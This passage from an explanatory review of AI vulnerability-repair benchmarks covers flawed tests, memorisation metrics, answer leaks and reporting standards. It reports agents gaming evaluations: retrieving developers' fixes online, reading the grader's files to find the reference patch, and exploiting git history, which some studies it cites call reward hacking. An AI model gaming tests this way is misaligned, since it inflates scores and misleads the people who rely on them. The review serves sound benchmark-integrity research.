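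He then tested five models, three from OpenAI and two from Poolside's Laguna family. Each model tried every vulnerability three times, once with the full advisory, once with a description of the attack but no location, and once with the location and only a hint about the flaw. This gave 60 runs per model and 300 in all. The agents could search and edit the code and run the project's tests, but they never saw the security tests.

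After publishing the results, Gatti Pinheiro found that five security tests rejected valid fixes. Correcting the tests raised the models' solve rates by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four of each model's 60 runs. The best model, GPT-5.5, now has a solve rate of 50%.

The corrections didn't change the ranking, but they made some differences between OpenAI and Laguna models statistically significant. After the corrections, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano were each significantly better than both Laguna models, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.040. This evidence is still fairly weak because each model's 60 runs cover only 20 vulnerabilities, so the runs are not independent. Gatti Pinheiro also describes these four comparisons as all the ones between the two families, but they leave out the two between GPT-5.4-mini and the Laguna models.

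The hidden tests also correctly rejected some patches that looked convincing. In JupyterHub, which lets several people share a server for interactive programming, a check against forged requests had exemptions that were too broad. GPT-5.4-mini found the right file and removed one exemption, but it left the one that attackers could use. The patch passed all the project's regression tests and failed only the security test.

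Four of the 20 vulnerabilities went unsolved by every model in every run. Gatti Pinheiro says the benchmark is not at fault, because the models never produced a sufficient fix for them. He may well be right, but the five faulty tests had also passed his original checks. There would be better evidence that the remaining tests are fair if they accepted correct fixes that differ from the official ones.

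### How many of PVBench's rejections might be mistaken

PVBench's false discovery rate of 42.3% is based on the assumption that all 1,250 patches that failed the developers' fix tests were incorrect. Yu and colleagues compared these patches with the developers' fixes but sorted them only by type of fault, with no category for correct patches that a test had rejected.

The 515 patches labeled "incorrect root cause" are the most open to doubt, because the label means only that a patch changed a different function than the developers did. If one function passes a missing value to another, a check in either may be enough, provided no other part of the program can pass the same bad value.

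Yu and colleagues nevertheless have a reasonable case that most of the rejected patches are bad. They argue that an edit in another function usually treats a symptom near the crash without fixing the cause. In the Python syntax-tree case, for example, the AI-generated patch stops the crash but still lets the program create an invalid object, which could cause trouble elsewhere. The 680 patches that violated a specification changed the right place, so the location of the edit isn't an issue for them.

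The patches that passed provide some further support, because some were less efficient than the developers' fix or took effect later in the program's execution. The fix tests therefore accept more than copies of the developers' solution.

The classification can't serve as independent evidence that the fix test was right, because its labels partly depend on the test result. A patch that adds a check later in the program can count as a correct but suboptimal repair if it passes the test. If it fails and the check is in another function, it counts as having the wrong root cause.

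The table shows how the false discovery rate would change if some of the 515 patches counted as acceptable and all the other rejections stood.

| Share of the 515 patches that are acceptable | False discovery rate | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 1.73 |
| One in five | 38.9% | 1.64 |
| All | 24.9% | 1.33 |

The last row is very unlikely, given what Yu and colleagues found when they read the patches. It is also not a strict limit, because some of the 680 supposed specification violations might be acceptable too. These could conceivably include a patch that rejects an invalid file with a different message.

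Yu and colleagues also judged 172 of the patches that passed the fix tests to be wrong. If fewer than 172 of the 1,250 rejections (14%) were mistaken, more than 42.3% of the patches accepted by the looser check were bad. The headline figure of 42.3% could therefore be about right even if some individual verdicts are wrong, because mistaken rejections and mistaken acceptances offset each other.

### Checking a hidden test with other correct fixes

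Benchmark designers can look for overly specific tests by collecting several correct fixes for the same vulnerability and running the hidden test on each. The people or systems that write these fixes shouldn't see the developers' fix or the test. Reviewers should judge whether each fix is correct before they learn the test result, because they may otherwise just accept that result. Ideally, they should also use held-out exploits to check each fix.

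The number of fixes matters. If a test wrongly rejects a share q of all correct fixes, the chance that it accepts n independently written ones is

(1 − q)^n

A test that rejects 30% of correct fixes has a 34% chance of accepting three in a row. The chance falls to 17% for five fixes and 4% for nine. If all nine patches come from the same model, their acceptance is weaker evidence that the test accepts correct fixes than the 4% figure suggests, because they may all take the same approach. Three fixes that use clearly different methods could be more informative.

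When a test rejects one of these fixes, someone has to read the failure and decide whether the test's requirement was reasonable. The benchmark should keep requirements that come from the documentation or existing code and drop those that someone could know only by reading the developers' fix, unless the task description states them. If the original exploit still works, the reviewers were wrong about the fix.

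The benchmark's developers must then make sure the revised test still catches bad patches. The libxml2 test could accept any error message as long as the program rejects the circular definition. But a patch that makes the program reject every file with a substitute element would also pass. They would need to add a harmless file in which one element properly substitutes for another, and check that the program still accepts it. They should also run the revised test on the vulnerable version and on some known bad patches, then grade every system's patches again.

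Reviewers checking an existing benchmark for mistaken rejections would naturally start with vulnerabilities that no system has repaired, such as the 59 in PVBench whose plausible patches all failed the developer's fix tests. A random sample from all 1,250 rejected patches would give a better estimate of how often the tests reject correct patches. If reviewers judged 100 sampled patches without knowing why each had failed, their estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

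## When the answer or the test setup affects the score

Even a perfect test can't show where a patch came from. Most benchmark vulnerabilities and their fixes are public. A model may have seen a fix during training, or an agent may find it during the test, and a copied fix passes every check. A good patch can also count as a failure because a command stalled or a grading script broke.

### Measuring memorisation

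A model can memorise a past fix from its training data and reproduce it when tested on the same vulnerability. Outsiders can't search commercial models' training data, so Shen and colleagues instead measured how closely AI-generated patches for SEC-bench's 300 tasks resemble the developers' fixes.

Exact match would miss many copies. For a flaw in the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same bounds check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it worded the error message differently, added a comment and changed a loop limit elsewhere. Comparing whole functions has the opposite problem, because unchanged code dominates the score. Shen and colleagues therefore adapted CodeBLEU into a measure called DiffBLEU:

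DiffBLEU = 0.3 · BLEU(Δ) + 0.3 · BLEU_weight(Δ) + 0.2 · Match_ast(C) + 0.2 · Match_df(C)

Δ stands for the edits in the two patches, and C for the nearby code that affects them through control flow or data flow. The measure distinguishes added tokens from removed ones, so adding a check doesn't look like deleting one. It also drops comments and replaces literal values, such as the text of an error message, with placeholders.

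Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. To choose this threshold, they had the model Kimi K2.6 write patches for 100 ARVO vulnerabilities, and three security researchers judged which patches were substantially similar to the developers' fixes. They then repeated the exercise on another 100 vulnerabilities. The threshold gave no false positives and a false omission rate of 1.1%, meaning about one in 90 patches below it was judged substantially similar.

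If these figures describe one sample of 100 patches, only about ten were above the threshold. Even with no false positives among those ten, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about one in four. The researchers also judged only whether the patches were similar, so the validation did not test whether Kimi had remembered the fixes.

### From 11% to 25%

Shen and colleagues tested each model in two settings. In the first, the model received only the function or structure the developers had changed, along with related macros. In the second, it worked as an agent with the whole repository, the PoC, and the build and test commands. The table shows the share of patches above 0.75.

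| Model and agent | Local code only | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

The increase is surprising because the models with only local code were given the location of the developers' change, while the agents had to find it. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra code helps a model recall the fix.

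A model may also produce a patch similar to the developers' fix by working it out. Once a programmer knows which length to check, what the limit is and which error code the project uses, there are few ways to write a missing bounds check. The OpenEXR patch is an example. An agent can look up the limit and the error code in other files instead of guessing them. It can also test its patch and discard a bad one, and bad patches probably resemble the developers' fix less often. Both advantages would raise the similarity scores even if the model had never seen the fix.

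A good control would run the same agents on vulnerabilities that developers fixed after the models' training ended. If 20% of those patches also scored above 0.75, memorisation would explain little of the 25%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace particular patches to training data, so the 25% is best read as the share of suspicious patches.

Codex passed 292 of the 300 SEC-bench tasks, and 66 of its patches were above the threshold. Even if all 66 were memorised, they would not explain most of its success. Counting them as failures would lower its pass rate from 97% to 75%. This calculation misses any fix that the model remembered but wrote differently.

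### Other evidence on memorisation

*AgenticRepair* (2026) tests a repair system built on GPT-5.2 on the same 300 tasks and reaches the opposite conclusion, that the system rarely reproduces the benchmark's patches. None of the system's 298 patches exactly matched the developers' fix, and the average overlap in changed lines was 12%.

However, the low average is weak evidence against memorisation, because that measure would miss many copies. It divides the number of changed lines that two patches share by the number that appear in either. The system's successful patches changed a median of 32 lines. If a 32-line patch contained every line of a five-line developer fix, the overlap would be only 5/32, or 16%.

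Wu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchChecker* that similarity alone can't separate memorisation from reasoning, so they estimate whether the model saw the fix in training. They first ask the model to complete code containing rare words that recur in the project, which is hard without having trained on that project. They then check whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. On models with public training data, the method wrongly flagged at most about 10% of unseen fixes as seen.

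They applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 ordinary bugs in Python projects. The best submission using Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76.8% of all the bugs and 70.1% of those whose fix the model had probably not seen. Among bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, it solved 8 of the 17 whose fix the model had probably seen and 6 of the other 25. That difference could be due to chance. The unseen group may also contain unusual bugs, because it consists largely of bugs whose fixes later disappeared from the code.

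The relative drop in the solve rate shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model. If vulnerabilities follow the same pattern, memorisation may now inflate repair rates by less than the similarity scores suggest. Le and colleagues add that a model that recalled the developers' fixes exactly should also pass the developers' tests, but many patches that stop the PoC fail those tests.

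### Moving the vulnerability into newer code

For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues made memorised fixes harder to use by transplanting each vulnerability into a newer version of its project. They reversed the developers' fix to create a change that restores the flaw, then searched the project's history for the newest version to which it could be applied. The program had to compile, the PoC had to cause the same error, and the original fix had to stop that error. If a version met these conditions, they tried a newer one. If not, they tried an older one, halving the remaining history each time.

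The old fix still worked at this point, so the researchers also rewrote the code around the flaw. One tool renamed variables, restructured loops, swapped blocks and operands, and inserted confusing code. Another made one further change, such as moving a condition into a new function. They repaired by hand anything these changes broke, and adapted the reference patch to fit the new code.

On PatchBench, almost no patches scored above 0.75. Out of 213 tasks each, Codex produced none, Claude Code produced three, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash produced two. About 40% of patches scored zero because they changed none of the places that the reference patch changed.

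This drop can't be attributed entirely to transplanting and rewriting, because PatchBench's fixes are also harder to locate, and an agent that edits the wrong function gets a low similarity score whatever it remembers. Running the agents on the original versions of the same 213 vulnerabilities would separate the two effects. Transplanting and rewriting do prevent an agent from pasting in the old fix unchanged, wherever it got it, but the agent could still remember the idea behind the fix and adapt it to the rewritten code.

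### When the agent can look up the answer

In Le and colleagues' case studies, agents found answers in three places. One agent used its default web access to search for the bug and retrieved the developers' fix before writing its patch. Another searched the project's git history, the record of past changes, for an earlier fix mentioned in the bug description and followed it almost line for line. An early version of the researchers' own test setup gave the third agent access to the grader's files, and it read a configuration file that pointed to the reference patch. Its edits were identical to the developers' fix.

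The first two patches were good, and they correctly passed both the PoC and the developers' hidden tests. But they aren't evidence that the agent could repair a vulnerability nobody has fixed yet. Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would also have searched the history, so the second case is better described as a badly prepared task than as cheating.

These leaks suggest that some agents may have looked up fixes, instead of remembering them, for the 25% of suspicious patches on SEC-bench. According to Le and colleagues, SEC-bench keeps each project's full git history and lets its containers connect to the internet. Shen and colleagues say they turned off web tools for PatchBench, but they don't mention doing so for the memorisation study.

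The case studies show that leaks happen, but not how much they raise repair rates, though there are some figures for ordinary programming tasks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro used a fix it had retrieved. An AI agent judged this by reading the transcripts. The model might have solved some of those tasks anyway, so it is more informative that its scores dropped sharply when the history was removed and internet access was restricted.

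Earlier models seem to have done this less. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US standards agency NIST, Hamin and Edelman report three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges. They found one for o3 and none for the nine other models. The tasks and test conditions differ from Jain's, so this is only weak evidence of a trend.

Leaks can also affect training, because rewarding patches that pass rewards a model as much for finding the answer as for working it out. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a Poolside model whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, enough to top the leaderboard. The first shortcut the paper describes is searching the local git history.

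### What the agent knows about the project

Le and colleagues also measured how ordinary prompt choices affect the score. They ran OpenCode with Claude Sonnet 4 on their 112 bugs, with and without the commands for building and testing each project. In another comparison, they kept the commands and added the PoC. They ran each setting once, and the table gives the number of successful patches before and after each change.

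| Bugs | Added to the prompt | Stop the PoC | Pass the developers' fix tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in C and C++ | Build and test commands | 18 → 23 | 7 → 9 |
| 62 in Go | Build and test commands | 45 → 43 | 25 → 26 |
| 25 in Rust | Build and test commands | 20 → 21 | 14 → 14 |
| 62 in Go | PoC as readable source code | 43 → 59 | 26 → 30 |
| 25 in C and C++ | Path to the PoC file | 23 → 23 | 9 → 9 |

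The commands raised the PoC rate for C and C++ from 72% to 92%. Le and colleagues attribute the gain to the many different build systems these projects use, whereas Go and Rust have standard commands that an agent can easily guess. The explanation is plausible, but the 20 points amount to five patches. If the commands made no difference, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time. Help Net Security reports the 20 points as a gain in the "success rate" without mentioning that the figure covers only the PoC check. The gain on the developers' tests was two patches.

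Adding the readable PoC to the prompt made a larger and more certain difference. It raised the PoC rate for Go by 26 percentage points, from 69% to 95%. The choice of check mattered about as much, since using the developers' tests instead of the PoC would have lowered the original rate by 27 points. The addition also raised the inflation factor from 1.65 to 1.97, because most of the additional patches that stopped the PoC still failed the developers' tests.

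The agent learned little from the PoC files for C and C++ because they are mostly unreadable data and the bug descriptions already included a sanitizer report. The PoC rate was also already 92%, so it had little room to improve.

### Stalls, clashes and exit codes

Claude Code was much slower than expected in some of Le and colleagues' runs because it was sending each shell command to a second, smaller model for a safety check, and the researchers had not set up access to that model. Each check timed out after about two minutes, and the command was then allowed. At that rate, fifteen commands would have used up the researchers' usual 30-minute limit. Changing one setting removed the delay, but it could easily have been mistaken for a lack of skill on difficult tasks, because large projects need more commands and were slowed most.

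Another fault caused a correct repair of Fiber, a web framework written in Go, to be marked as a failure. The agent fixed the flaw and extended one of the project's tests to cover it. The developers had edited the same test file in their own fix, so the grader could not add the developers' new test. Le and colleagues saw such conflicts in up to 32% of cases in a full run. They now restore the affected test files before adding the developers' tests, which also undoes any changes an agent might have made to weaken those files.

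Small rules in the grading script can also change the score. *AgenticRepair* reports results on 200 SEC-bench vulnerabilities with and without the requirement that the program finish with exit code 0. Under this rule, the full system's repairs fell from 160 to 150. A single-agent version's fell from 112 to 61, almost as large a relative drop as PatchBench's average. The rule nearly doubles the apparent advantage of using several agents, from 24 percentage points to 44.5. It may also reject good patches that make the program correctly refuse a malformed file and exit with a nonzero code.

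How the agent delivers its patch also affects the score. The system failed 80 of the 300 tasks, 53 of them because the grader could not apply its patch file. If all 53 files had contained good repairs, the repair rate would have been 91% instead of 73%. The true loss must be smaller than those 18 points. PatchBench avoids such failures by having agents edit the code directly.

### The nine pitfalls

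Le and colleagues list nine features of a benchmark that can change its scores even when the model stays the same. They reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets for these features. Five are used with AI agents, five come from earlier research on automated repair, and three are collections of vulnerabilities with nothing to run.

| Pitfall | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Build and test instructions | No benchmark measured their effect |
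| Internet access | None blocked it at the network level |
| Access to the grader's files | None had a complete system of permissions |
| Time limits and hidden behavior of the agent program | Few documented their limits, and none monitored hidden calls to other models |
| Clashes between the agent's tests and the grader's | SWE-bench and its multilingual version did not handle them |
| Choice of check | SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix relied on the PoC alone |
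| Form of the PoC | None documented or controlled it |
| Source of the code and its history | Six kept the full git history |
| Choice of programming languages | Each runnable security benchmark covered only Java or only C and C++ |

None of the five benchmarks used with agents avoided all nine. PatchAgent's came closest, because its agent has only three tools and no shell or web access. However, its code-reading tool could still reach part of the git history.

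The review shows which benchmarks are exposed to these problems, but Le and colleagues did not rerun them to measure how much the published scores would change. It also leaves out most of the newer security benchmarks. Of the eight compared at the start, it covers only SEC-bench and Vul4C. It omits PatchEval, for example, which has runnable cases in three languages.

### What a published score must state

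Le and colleagues propose a short reporting checklist covering the prompt, the tools, the source code, the checks and the reasons for failure. Together with the other results on memorisation and grading rules, it suggests that a published repair rate should come with at least these details:

- the full prompt, including any build and test commands, and the form of any PoC the agent received;
- the agent program, the model version and the tools, including any access to the internet;
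- the source of the code, and whether the git history and the grader's files were out of the agent's reach;
- the date when the model's training data ended, and how many of the fixes were public by then;
- the limits on time, steps and money, and the number of attempts;
- every check on the patch, including the rule for exit codes;
- the number of failures due to timeouts, patches that would not apply and faults in the grader, and how each kind was counted.

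Le and colleagues also recommend reporting results with and without any PoC or build scripts, which would show how much the score depends on them.

Some problems are found only after publication, so researchers should also release the agents' transcripts. NIST cites SWE-bench, whose public logs let others check how much the git history loophole had affected the leaderboard.
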